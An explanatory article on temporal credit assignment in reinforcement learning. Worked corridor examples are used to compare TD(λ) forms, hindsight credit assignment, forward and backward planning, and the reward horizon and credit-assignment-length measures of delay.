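# Forward-Looking Credit Assignment and Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

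## Actions, rewards and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numbers that score the results (rewards), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Nobody tells it which action was right. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so a single number scores a whole game of moves, some good and some probably bad. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action contributed to the rewards that followed. The problem is commonly thought to get worse as rewards get sparser, meaning that they occur at few steps or in few episodes, but the reason for this is less settled than it sounds.

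### A corridor with ten pairs of doors

A corridor has ten cells, each with a left door and a right door. Both doors lead to the next cell, or to the exit from the last cell, so every walk takes ten steps whichever doors the agent chooses. Each left door has one coin behind it, and each right door has two. The agent does not know this at the start.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the formal framework, defines nearly all the standard terms for such a task. The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the cell number. A proper state includes everything about the past that affects the future. The cell number is enough because the coins ahead do not depend on the doors already chosen. The *action* is the choice of door, and the *reward* is the 1 or 2 coins behind it. A complete walk is an *episode*, and its length, T, is 10.

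A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An untrained agent might follow the random policy, which gives each door a probability of 0.5. The best policy is to go right every time. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Under the best policy, the return is 20 from cell 1 and 10 from cell 6. Under the random policy, the return from cell 1 ranges from 10 to 20 and averages 15.

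Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a *discount*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each further step of waiting. With γ = 0.9, the two coins behind the tenth right door count for 0.77 as seen from cell 1, and the best possible return falls from 20 to about 13.0. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. The corridor ends, so the numbers from here on are undiscounted.

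The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return of taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent takes the right door in cell 1 and then chooses at random, its expected return is 2 coins plus an average of 1.5 from each of the nine remaining doors, or 15.5. For the left door, it is 14.5. Both Q-values depend on the policy, and if the agent always goes right after cell 1, they rise to 20 and 19.

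The *value* of a state is the average Q-value of the policy's actions there, and an action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus that average. Under the random policy, cell 1 has a value of 15, so the right door has an advantage of +0.5 and the left door −0.5. The *greedy action* is the one with the highest Q-value, which is the right door in every cell.

The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value, though the word "greedy" can misleadingly suggest taking the largest immediate reward. Suppose the left door in cell 1 hid five coins but led straight out of the building. Going left would give a larger next reward than going right, five coins against two, but the greedy action would still be to go right because its Q-value is 15.5, against 5 for going left.

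### Dense, sparse and delayed

The coins in this corridor are a *dense* reward because there is something to collect at every step. In a variant called the payday corridor, the agent instead receives the total from all ten doors at the exit. The best policy is the same, and so are the Q-values in cell 1 under random play, 15.5 and 14.5. (The state now has to include the running total, since that affects the final payment.) But the first nine steps bring no reward, and the agent waits nine steps to collect what it earned at the first door. The reward is now *delayed*, meaning it comes some steps after the action that earned it.

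The payday reward has also become *sparse* across steps, but not across episodes, because every walk ends with a payment of at least ten coins. People use "sparse" in both senses. A jackpot corridor, where the clerk hands over 20 coins if all ten doors were right and nothing otherwise, has a reward that is sparse in both. An agent that chooses at random gets all ten right once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average, so this reward comes as late as the payday reward but far less often.

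Rewards can also be rare without being delayed. If each cell had a thousand doors instead of two, with two coins behind one door and nothing behind the rest, the agent would get the coins immediately whenever it opened the right door. But a random walk down this corridor would find any coins in only about one episode out of a hundred.

| Corridor | Reward | Delay after the first door | Random episodes with any reward |
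|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 or 2 coins behind each door | none | all |
| Payday | the same coins, in one sum at the exit | 9 steps | all |
| Jackpot | 20 coins at the exit if all ten doors were right | 9 steps | 1 in 1,024 |
| Thousand-door | 2 coins behind one door per cell | none | about 1 in 100 |

Chess, with the rewards described above, is closest to the payday corridor. The reward comes late, but nearly every game that does not end in a draw gives one. A robot that must find the exit of a large maze by chance before it gets any reward is closer to the jackpot.

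### Credit assignment, exploration and memory

Marvin Minsky raised the credit assignment problem in 1961, asking how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) quotes half a dozen later restatements and finds that they all come back to Minsky's question. Sutton (1984) wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem, titled *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The word "temporal" distinguishes it from the problems of assigning credit among a neural network's parameters or among the members of a team of agents.

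Another corridor isolates the credit assignment problem. The clerk pays 20 coins if the agent went right at the first door and nothing if it went left, and the other nine doors make no difference. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar small task. A random agent gets paid in half of its episodes, so it has no trouble finding the reward. But after one paid walk, all ten choices are equally good candidates for the cause. Giving each door two coins of credit would be wrong for every door, because the first deserves all 20 and the others none. After a second paid walk, the agent can rule out the doors where its choice changed. It went right at the first door both times, but on average it also repeated its choice at four or five of the other nine, and it needs more walks to rule those out.

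This corridor also shows that a Q-value is not quite the same as credit. Once the agent has gone right at the first door, every later door has a Q-value of 20, though none of them affects the reward. Their advantages are all 0, while the first door's advantage under random play is +10. Advantage looks like the better measure of what an action contributed, but there is no agreed definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues list nine measures of an action's influence in current use, including Q-value and advantage, and describe a trade-off among them. A measure of true causal influence would remain useful when the task changes, but an agent can hardly learn one from experience. Q-values are easier to learn but contain little beyond what the agent needs to choose an action in the current task.

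Exploration is the separate problem of finding rewards in the first place. In the jackpot corridor, an agent that chooses at random has about a 38% chance of going a thousand episodes without a single coin. Until it reaches the first jackpot, it has no credit to assign, so a better method of assigning credit will not help it. Sutton (1992), in *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, named trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of the field. A task can have either one without the other, as the thousand-door and payday corridors do.

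Memory is a third problem, and people confuse it with credit assignment more often because both involve the distant past. Suppose a sign at the entrance is either red or green, and the only coins are behind the tenth pair of doors, on the left if the sign was red and on the right if it was green. Assigning credit is easy here because the coins immediately follow the decisive action, but the agent has to remember the sign ten cells later. An agent that knows only its cell number can do no better than chance. The corridor in which only the first door counts is the reverse case. The policy needs no memory, since the agent only has to go right at the start, but the reward arrives nine steps after the action that earned it, so the learning algorithm still has to keep some record of the first door. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL? Decoupling Memory from Credit Assignment* (2023) treats the two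 as separate demands on an agent.

### Two ways to learn a value

Most learning algorithms assign credit using estimates of Q-values or state values, and there are two basic ways to improve these estimates.

*Monte Carlo learning* updates its estimate at the end of the episode, moving it towards the return that the agent observed. Suppose the agent follows the random policy in the original corridor and already has the right values, 15 for cell 1 and 13.5 for cell 2. It opens the right door and gets 2 coins, but by bad luck the other nine doors bring only 11. The return is 13, so if each update covers a tenth of the gap, the estimate for cell 1 falls from 15 to 14.8. Single returns are noisy, but over many visits their average converges to the true value.

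*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* updates a value estimate after each step by moving it towards the next reward plus the next value estimate. After the first door that sum is 2 + 13.5 = 15.5, so the estimate for cell 1 rises from 15 to 15.05, and the bad luck further down the corridor has no effect on this update. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises its predictions for days like Monday straight away, without waiting for Saturday's outcome as the conventional method does.

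An estimate of the outcome can be a better training target than the outcome itself. Sutton illustrated this with a board game in which one position is known from long experience to lose nine times out of ten. A player reaches a new position for the first time, moves from there into the bad one, and then happens to win. A method that learns only from final outcomes classifies the new position as winning, while TD learning classifies it as bad, which is almost certainly correct. This works because the estimate for the bad position was already good. Early in training the estimates are mostly wrong, and TD learning then copies the errors of one state into the state before it.

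### Why dense rewards ought to be easier

Other things equal, dense rewards are usually thought to make a task easier, because the agent gets immediate feedback on each action, while in a sparse task the feedback comes late or not at all. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* describes this as common wisdom, draws from it the view that sparse rewards require credit assignment over long periods, and then defines the length of those periods.

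The corridors partly support the intuition. In the original corridor, an agent can see behind all twenty doors in two episodes by making ten choices in the first and the ten opposite choices in the second. In the payday corridor, the choice of first door changes the total by one coin, while random choices at the other nine doors shift it up or down by about 1.5 coins (one standard deviation). The agent needs about 36 random episodes before the gap between the two first doors reaches two standard errors. So the agent needs many more episodes when the same coins arrive later.

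But the agent needs some of those episodes only because it chooses at random. If it went left at every door once, then changed its choice at one door per episode, it would know the right choice at every door after eleven episodes. The payday clerk also mixed the coins together as well as holding them back. Had he paid at the exit in ten envelopes, each marked with the number of its door, the delay would have been the same and two episodes would again have been enough. Other things are hard to keep equal, because making a dense reward sparse nearly always changes at once how late the feedback comes, how often it comes, and how much information it gives the agent about any single action.

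The thousand-door corridor is hard even without a delay, and the corridor with the numbered envelopes is easy despite a long one. What, then, makes sparse rewards hard? And how can one measure how far into the future an action's effects reach, when they may begin at once or many steps later, and may stop soon or last until the end of the episode?

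## Looking back from a reward and looking ahead from an action

In the corridor where only the first door counts, the clerk hands over 20 coins at the exit if the agent went right in cell 1. In the *backward view* of credit assignment, we start at the exit and ask which of the ten choices earned the coins. In the *forward view*, we start in cell 1 and ask how going right will affect the rewards still to come.

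The backward view is older. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* traces it to Minsky and to Sutton's thesis, but uses the forward view in its own definitions. Later authors have mostly kept the backward wording. Of the six restatements that Pignatelli and colleagues quote, five start from an outcome and look back at past decisions. The sixth, from Mesnard and colleagues (2021), starts from the action and looks ahead to its influence on future rewards.

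The forward question can be answered before the agent moves, because it concerns the average over everything that might follow, while the backward question needs an outcome that has already happened. The forward answer can also include when an action changes the reward. In the original corridor, going right at the first door instead of left adds one coin to the next reward and changes nothing afterwards. In the payday corridor, the same choice changes nothing for nine steps and then adds one coin to the tenth reward. An observer at the exit could count the same nine steps backwards, but would first have to work out which door to count to.

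### The two forms of TD(λ)

Textbooks also use "forward view" and "backward view" in a narrower sense, for two ways of computing the updates in TD(λ). Sutton introduced this algorithm in 1988, and it spans the range between TD learning and Monte Carlo learning. Both ways estimate ordinary values, which concern future rewards, so an agent that runs the "backward view" of TD(λ) is still answering the forward question. Calling them the forward and backward *forms* avoids confusion.

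Suppose an episode passes through three states, A, B and C, and brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1. There is no discount, and all value estimates start at 0. The *n-step return* from a state is the sum of the next n rewards plus the current value estimate of the state the agent then reaches. From A, the one-step return is 0 plus the estimate for B, which is also 0. The two-step return is 0 as well. The three-step return is 1, and it needs no estimate because it runs to the end of the episode. TD learning uses the one-step return as its target, and Monte Carlo learning uses the full return.

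TD(λ) uses a weighted average of them all, the *λ-return*, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With N steps left in the episode and G(n) for the n-step return, van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, give it as

λ-return = (1 − λ) × [G(1) + λG(2) + … + λᴺ⁻²G(N−1)] + λᴺ⁻¹G(N).

Each return has λ times the weight of the next shorter one, and the full return gets the remaining weight. If λ = 0.5, the weights from A are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the λ-return is 0.25. From B, the one-step return of 0 and the full return of 1 each have a weight of 0.5, so the λ-return is 0.5. From C, only the full return exists, so the λ-return is 1. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

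After the episode ends, the forward form moves the estimate for each visited state towards its λ-return. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates for A, B and C rise from 0 to 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1.

The backward form calculates changes to the estimates after every step. It keeps an *eligibility trace* for each state, a number that *Eligibility Traces*, a set of lecture slides, describes as "a short-term, fading memory". The trace goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at each later step (here 0.5, since γ is 1). After each step the agent also calculates the *TD error*, which is the reward plus the estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present one. It multiplies this error by each state's trace and by the step size to get the change to that state's estimate. In the example, the first two TD errors are 0 and the third is 1. By then the traces of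 A, B and C are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the changes are 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the same as before. Targets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would produce these changes, although the backward form never calculates a target.

A second episode with the same rewards makes it easier to see why the two forms agree. The estimates are now 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, so the three TD errors are 0.025, 0.05 and 0.9. If the agent saves up the changes and applies them at the end, the backward form fills in this table one column at a time (before multiplying by the step size):

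| State | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| B | – | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| C | – | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The forward form gives each row's total directly. From A, the three n-step returns are 0.05, 0.1 and 1, which give a λ-return of 0.3. This is 0.275 more than the old estimate of 0.025.

The rows and columns always agree because the intermediate estimates cancel. Summing the first two TD errors from A adds and subtracts the estimate for B, leaving the two-step return minus the estimate for A. In general, the n-step return minus the current estimate equals the sum of the next n TD errors. The TD error k steps later is included in every n-step return longer than k, and the weights of those returns add up to λᵏ. With a discount, the factor is (γλ)ᵏ, which equals the fraction of the trace that remains after k steps.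 *Equality of schemes using backward and forward updates*, a page of course notes, sets out the algebra for the general case, in which a state can occur more than once.

### Updating before the episode ends

In practice, agents that use TD(λ) usually update their estimates after every step instead of saving up the changes. This generally works better, but the proof no longer holds. It relies on the estimate for B cancelling when the agent adds it in one TD error and subtracts it in the next, and the two terms don't fully cancel if the estimate has changed in between. *True Online TD(λ)* (van Seijen and Sutton, 2014) also identifies a more basic obstacle: the λ-return includes rewards that the agent has not received yet, so no algorithm that updates at every step can match it exactly.

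This problem does not affect the three-state example. In *Forward and backward view of elegibility traces*, Carnaúba (2016) asked on a mailing list whether the two forms also agree step by step when the agent never returns to a state. Sutton replied that he thought so, provided that each state has its own entry in a table. van Seijen and colleagues had already proved a result that covers this case. The problem arises when the agent revisits states, or when several states share the parameters used to calculate their values.

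Van Seijen and colleagues show how large the discrepancy can get with a single state that leads back to itself until the episode ends with a reward of 1. Its true value is 1. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, λ is 1, the step size is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0. Ten successive updates, each closing a fifth of the remaining gap, would bring the estimate to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. But the trace grows by 1 at every step and reaches 10 by the time the reward arrives, so TD(λ) makes a single change of 0.2 × 10 × 1 and the estimate becomes 2. After another ten-step episode it is back at 0. With a step size of 0.3, the estimates after successive episodes are 3, −3 and 9, and they keep growing in magnitude. They also proved that the discrepancy vanishes as the step size approaches zero, but small steps make learning slow.

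*True online TD(λ)* fixes this by giving each state a target that uses only what has happened so far. After one step, A gets a target based on one reward. After two steps, the agent goes back to its original estimates, updates A again with a target based on two rewards, and then updates B. Redoing every update at each step would take more and more memory and computation as the episode goes on, but van Seijen and Sutton proved that adding two terms to the ordinary trace updates gives exactly the same estimates after every step, at any step size, without this growth. In the one-state example, true online TD(λ) reaches 0.89. When van Seijen and colleagues compared the algorithms on random chains of states, data from a prosthetic arm and an Atari game, the true online version often learned faster and never more slowly.

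The proof covers values stored in a table or calculated as a weighted sum of features. It does not cover neural networks, for which traces have a further defect. A network's trace stores the direction in which the parameters had to move to raise an earlier state's value when the state was visited, but that direction can change as the parameters change. *From Past to Future* (Gupta, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which a better-than-expected outcome lowers the estimate for an earlier state when it should raise it. Recalculating the direction for every earlier state would fix this, but the computation required would grow with the length of the episode, which traces were meant to avoid.

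### Hindsight credit assignment

Eligibility traces assign credit backwards from each reward, but based only on how much time has passed since each action. The version of TD(λ) that learns Q-values keeps a trace for each state-action pair. Suppose that an agent with all its estimates at 0 uses this version with λ = 0.5 in the corridor where only the first door counts, and receives the reward. The estimate for the last door it chose changes 512 times as much as the estimate for the first, although only the first door mattered. More episodes correct this, because information about the reward gradually spreads back through the later estimates to cell 1. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, call time a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but one that an agent could improve on by learning. Their method estimates the probability that the agent had taken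 a particular action, given what happened later.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first leads to success 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and a success brings a reward of 1 at some later step. In 1,000 episodes, the agent takes each action 500 times and gets 150 successes from the first and 50 from the second, so its average reward is 0.2. Of the 200 successes, 150 began with the first action, so given a success, the probability that the agent took the first action is 0.75, compared with 0.5 before the outcome is known. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, and multiplying it by the average reward gives 0.3, the Q-value of the first action. For the second action, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the Q-value is 0.1.

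This is Bayes' rule. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy takes action a, and h(a|y) for the probability that the agent took a, given that it later reached state y. Then

h(a|y) / π(a) = P(y|a) / P(y).

The right-hand side is the factor by which the action makes y more or less likely. A Q-value is an average of later rewards in which each outcome is weighted by P(y|a). The agent gets the same number if it averages over all its episodes, where outcomes are weighted by P(y), and multiplies each reward by the ratio. In the full theorem, each later reward has its own ratio, based on the state in which it occurred, and the action's immediate reward is added without a ratio.

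The ratio doesn't measure how often the outcome occurs. In the corridor where the jackpot requires going right at all ten doors, an agent that won the jackpot must have gone right at the first door, so the ratio is 2. But a random agent averages only 20/1,024 coins per episode. Twice that is about 0.04, the Q-value of going right at the first door under random play.

With this method, an agent can learn from an episode about actions it did not take. A success that began with the first action also counts towards the average for the second, with a ratio of 0.5. The method also reduces variance. If an action has no bearing on whether the agent reaches a certain state, the ratio is 1, and the reward there does not affect the action's advantage. In the original corridor, the agent reaches cell 7 whichever door it chose in cell 1, so the coins behind the later doors do not count and the advantage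 of the first right door is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, without any noise. A Monte Carlo return for the same door also includes the random variation from the other nine doors. In the payday corridor, however, the running total is part of the state, and a high total makes it slightly more likely that the agent went right at the first door, so the final payment stays in the calculation.

A second version of the method looks back from the return instead of from a later state, and inverts the ratio. An action's advantage is the average of (1 − π/h) × return over the episodes that begin with it. After a success with the first action, the factor is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or a third. Episodes that begin with this action succeed 30% of the time, so its advantage is 0.1, which matches its success rate minus the policy's average, 0.3 − 0.2. The theorem assumes that the action could have led to any return the policy can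 produce. This assumption fails in the corridor where only the first door counts, because going left never leads to 20 coins. Every episode that begins on the left returns 0, so the formula gives the left door an advantage of 0 when its true advantage is −10.

These calculations used exact probabilities, but a real agent has to learn h from experience. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is manageable because it is an ordinary prediction problem (guess the action from the two states) and there are usually far fewer actions than states. In one of their small tests, the first choice decides a final reward of +1 or −1, with noisy and indistinguishable steps in between. The version that looks back from states handled the noise best. The version that looks back from returns did about as well as a standard method, because it had to learn the noise too. In another test, the informative state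 was hidden from the agent, and looking back from returns still helped while looking back from states failed.

The harder problem is that h depends on the policy, which changes as the agent learns. Suppose that the agent in the two-action example now takes the first action 90% of the time, which makes its average reward 0.28. The correct h for the first action after a success is now 0.96. If the agent still uses the old figures of 0.75 and 0.25, it will estimate Q-values of about 0.23 for the first action and 0.7 for the second, and conclude that the worse action is much better. In the experiments in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) found that this kind of lag was the main weakness of the state version. With a perfect h, the method clearly beat the standard one on every task in the thesis. Mesnard and colleagues have since extended the idea to look back from everything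 that followed an action instead of a single state.

### Planning in both directions

An agent can also learn a model of its environment and use it to improve its estimates between real steps, which is called *planning*. A forward model predicts the next state and reward from a given state and action. A backward model predicts which states probably came before a given one.

Suppose an agent in a corridor has just revised its estimate for cell 2, so its estimate for cell 1 now needs revising too. A backward model goes straight from cell 2 to cell 1. With a forward model, the agent first has to find the states that lead directly to cell 2, and in a large environment it may waste time on unrelated states. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) examines when each kind of planning works better.

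One experiment compared forward and backward planning on random networks of states in three layers. When 500 states led to 50, and those to 5, backward planning reduced the errors in the value estimates faster, because new information about one late state affects the values of many earlier ones, and each earlier state has few possible successors to average over. When 5 states led to 50, and those to 500, forward planning reduced the errors faster, because the value of a state with hundreds of possible successors depends on an average over all of them. A forward model supplies that average in one update, while a backward model corrects the state from one successor at a time.

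Errors in the two kinds of model also have different effects. A mistaken forward model makes the agent update its estimate for a real state based on an imaginary future. A backward model that invents a predecessor does less harm, because the agent applies correct information to a state that does not exist. The backward model can still mislead the agent by naming a real state as a predecessor when it is not one. But in a maze with random transitions, Chelu and colleagues found that errors in the backward model hurt learning less than errors in the forward model. Backward planning also sped up the search for the best policy when rewards were random, although with extremely random rewards even the backward model failed to capture what was going on.

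Backward models depend on the policy for the same reason h does. How often the agent reached cell 2 from one neighbour rather than another depends partly on where it tends to walk. Chelu and colleagues show that giving the model the agent's action as an input does not remove this dependence. A forward model that takes the action as an input does not depend on the policy, so it remains valid when the policy changes.

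### The same value by different routes

In all of these methods, the updates train estimates of future reward. When Chelu and colleagues' agent plans backwards, it uses the model to find an earlier state, then moves that state's estimate towards the reward plus the next state's estimate, as in any TD update. Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and arrives at the same Q-value, 0.3, as averaging the returns of the first action. Gupta and colleagues define a "bidirectional" value that adds the rewards already collected to those still to come, but they use it to help learn the ordinary forward value.

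Whether an agent looks back or ahead affects when it does the work, how much it stores and how noisy its updates are. The forward form of TD(λ) has to store the episode and wait for it to finish, while the backward form spreads the work over the steps and stores only the traces. Both give the same total update, with the same variance. Looking back with h can lower the variance, but the agent then has to learn h as well, and relearn it whenever its policy changes. None of these methods changes the Q-values of a given policy or the step at which an action first affects the rewards. On its first walk down the corridor where only the first door counts, an agent using any of them cannot find out whether it chose well until it reaches the clerk.

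## The view that sparse rewards are hard because feedback comes late

On this view, sparse rewards are hard because the longer an agent waits for the result of an action, the harder it is to connect the two. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor where only the first door affects whether it gets a reward at the end. If the corridor has a hundred doors instead of ten, the agent has a hundred possible causes to consider when it gets the reward.

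Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons why delayed rewards make learning harder. The later a reward comes, the more decisions lie between it and the action being evaluated, and the less information it provides about that action. The number of situations the agent could reach in the meantime also grows exponentially with the delay, so the agent needs more samples to learn what usually follows the action.

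TD learning adds a third reason. Suppose the agent remembers which door it chose first, all its estimates start at 0, and it updates them after every step. On the first rewarded walk, only the estimate for cell 10 changes, because every earlier step led to a cell whose estimate was still 0. On the second rewarded walk, the estimate for cell 9 changes too. The reward does not affect the estimate for the first door until the tenth rewarded walk, or the hundredth if there are a hundred doors.

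Laud and DeJong also tested the view by giving an agent the same kind of feedback at different delays. A simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as it could in about 30 actions. It learned by Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the Q-values of the best policy, and it received extra rewards from a formula that had helped it in earlier work. With an extra reward after every action, the robot first reached an average of 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It took 2,700 episodes with an extra reward after every 5 actions, 4,500 with one after every 15, and 7,000 with no extra rewards.

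However, these runs differed in more than the delay. At the end of each interval, the robot received the average of that interval's extra rewards, so the feedback did not show which of the 5 or 15 actions had been good. In the same way, the payday clerk's single sum does not show what each door paid. Replacing five rewards with their average also cuts the total extra reward to a fifth. The robot learned more slowly when feedback was later, more mixed and weaker, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these three changes.

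### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong explained these results with a measure called the *reward horizon*, H. A task has a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions:

1. Take any state that the best policy can reach. An agent that plans only for the next H steps, and plans them as well as possible, will choose the right first action for the whole task (up to a small chance of error).
2. The agent can find this plan from a reasonable number of trials.

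H is 1 in the original corridor, because the next reward shows which door is better. H is 10 in the payday corridor, because an agent in cell 1 that looks only nine steps ahead sees no reward.

The second condition concerns noise. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the best policy's return over H steps, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of a competitor. Laud and DeJong call the following quantity the *variance-mean ratio* and require it to stay below some bound:

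√(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂).

By their formula, the number of trials an agent needs of each of two policies to pick the better one with 95% confidence is about 2.7 times the square of this ratio. Suppose the better action brings 0.01 coins more at the next step and 100 coins more at the fifth, and every reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 coins. The agent would need over five million trials of each action if it compared only the next reward, but just one if it compared the sum of the next five. Looking one step ahead would be enough if the agent knew the exact averages, but since it has to estimate them from noisy rewards, five steps is the useful horizon.

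The horizon, H, determines how long a simple algorithm called HORIZON_LEARN takes to learn. In a state where the best action is not yet known, the agent tries every possible policy for the next H steps, many times each, and keeps the first action of the policy with the highest average reward. It then marks the state as known and continues to the states that follow. It stops after a long enough run of episodes in which it visits only known states.

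Laud and DeJong proved an upper bound on the number of episodes this takes. The bound grows exponentially with H because the number of policies to try does. With two actions and no randomness in the environment, there are 1,024 policies for ten steps and over a million for twenty. The bound also depends on the number of states that a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states. A huge maze with rewards all along the route can therefore take fewer episodes to learn than a small one with a single reward at the exit.

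This is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a better algorithm may not need exponentially more trials as the horizon grows. At the first door of the payday corridor, HORIZON_LEARN would try 1,024 policies, while an agent that changes one door at a time needs only eleven episodes. The number of trials grows exponentially because HORIZON_LEARN tries every combination of doors separately, which a delayed reward does not require.

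### The credit assignment length

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues proposed a measure without the noise condition, the *credit assignment length* c. It is roughly the number of steps before the better action leads to more reward than the alternatives.

They build it from the *n-step reward sum* of an action, which is the expected reward over the next n steps if the agent takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards:

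S(n) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ.

Unlike the n-step return in TD(λ), this sum does not include an estimate of the rewards after the first n. S(1) is the expected next reward, and when n covers the rest of the episode, S(n) is the Q-value.

The definition of c has three levels. The first is a single *history*, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The history takes the place of the state when the agent cannot see its whole situation. For a given history and policy, c is the smallest n at which the greedy action's n-step reward sum is strictly greater than that of every non-greedy action. If several actions tie for the highest Q-value, only one of them needs to meet this condition. In the original corridor, the right door has the higher reward sum after one step, so c is 1. In the payday corridor, c is 10 in cell 1 and 5 in cell 6.

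At the second level, a policy's c is the largest c of any history that can occur under it, so c is 10 in the payday corridor. Because this is a worst case, one slow decision among a thousand quick ones gives the policy a large c, however rarely the agent faces that decision.

The third level is the task, whose c is the smallest c of any of its optimal policies. Suppose one of two doors leads nowhere and the other leads to a room where the agent can take a coin immediately or one step later. Without a discount, both ways of taking the coin are optimal. The better door has yielded more reward than the other after two steps if the agent takes the coin immediately and after three if it waits, so the task has a c of 2. Ni and colleagues give a small example with the same two values.

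They also connect c to TD(0), the version of TD learning with one-step targets. If an agent updates from the last step of a finished episode to the first, each update carries information about the rewards one step further back. An action that looks better than the alternatives only once ten rewards are counted therefore needs ten updates. An agent that updates from the first step to the last needs the same ten updates, but it has to go through ten episodes in the environment to make them.

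Ni and colleagues conclude that if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, c is T for every policy, because no first action can earn more reward than another before the last step. This is true whenever the first choice affects the reward. But in the corridor with the red or green sign, the coins come only at the end and only the tenth choice matters, so c is 1. Their benchmarks include a similar task, TMaze Long, in which the agent can only walk forwards until it makes one choice at the end.

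The first nine cells have a value of 1 by convention. When all actions are equally good, there are no non-greedy actions to beat, so the condition holds trivially at n = 1. This is harmless when the choice really does not matter, but it can also give c = 1 to an agent whose rewards contain nothing to learn from. For example, suppose an agent in the jackpot corridor has a policy of going left at every door. Even if it tries the right door in cell 1, it will go left in cell 2 and lose the jackpot. All its Q-values are 0, so c is 1, the same as in the corridor where each door shows its coins immediately.

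In the jackpot corridor, c is 10 under both the random policy and the best policy. The task's c depends only on optimal policies, so it describes an agent's wait once it plays well. The payday corridor also has a c of 10, though an untrained agent receives rewards far more often there.

### When an effect begins, settles and ends

An action's effect on later rewards can be more complicated than a single delayed reward. Suppose the better action brings +1, then −3, then +5, while the alternative brings nothing. The better action's total is 1 after one step, −2 after two and 3 after three, so it is ahead, then behind, then permanently ahead. c is 1 because it records only the first lead.

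The table compares this action with four others. In each case, the alternative always brings 0.

| Rewards from the better action | First effect | First lead (c) | Lead for good | Last effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 |
| +1 at each of 100 steps | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 100 |
| nine zeros, then +1 | step 10 | step 10 | step 10 | step 10 |
| +1, −3, +5 | step 1 | step 1 | step 3 | step 3 |
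| −1, 0, +5 | step 1 | step 3 | step 3 | step 3 |

The action in the last row is an investment. It lowers the rewards immediately and does not pull ahead until the third step, so c is not exactly the time at which an action begins to affect the rewards. Nor does c measure how long the effect lasts. It is 1 in both of the first two rows, but one effect lasts a single step and the other lasts a hundred.

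Even when c is 1, one step of feedback isn't enough for the agent to choose well, because calculating c requires knowing the greedy action, which the agent is still trying to find. Suppose the final reward in the fourth row were +1 instead of +5. The action would then bring −1 in total, so the greedy choice would be to do nothing, which pulls ahead at the second step. After one step, the agent sees the same thing in both cases: the action has brought 1 and doing nothing has brought 0. Yet the action is the right choice only when the final reward is +5.

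The reward horizon has a similar weakness. In the original example, an agent that looks ahead one or three steps picks the right action, but an agent that looks ahead two steps picks the wrong one. Horizons of 1 and 3 therefore both meet Laud and DeJong's first condition.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that c does not account for the variance of intermediate rewards, even though this variance makes credit assignment harder. In the example with 0.01 coins at the first step and 100 at the fifth, c is 1, although an agent would need millions of trials to detect the difference at the first step. They also note that no existing program can calculate c for an arbitrary task. For a small environment with known states, the computation grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the square of the episode length, so they estimated c for existing benchmarks by hand.

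### Two mazes that separate memory from delay

The benchmark estimates show that long episodes do not always mean long credit assignment. Some of them are in this table, where "whole" means that the best policy has to remember something for the entire episode:

| Task | Longest episode (T) | Memory the best policy needs | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMaze Long | 100 | whole | 1 |
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | whole | 1 |
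| Passive Visual Match | 1,030 | whole | at most 18 |
| Memory Maze | 4,000 | long | at most 225 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 step | T |
| Episodic MuJoCo | 1,000 | 1 step | T |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | T |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | whole | T |

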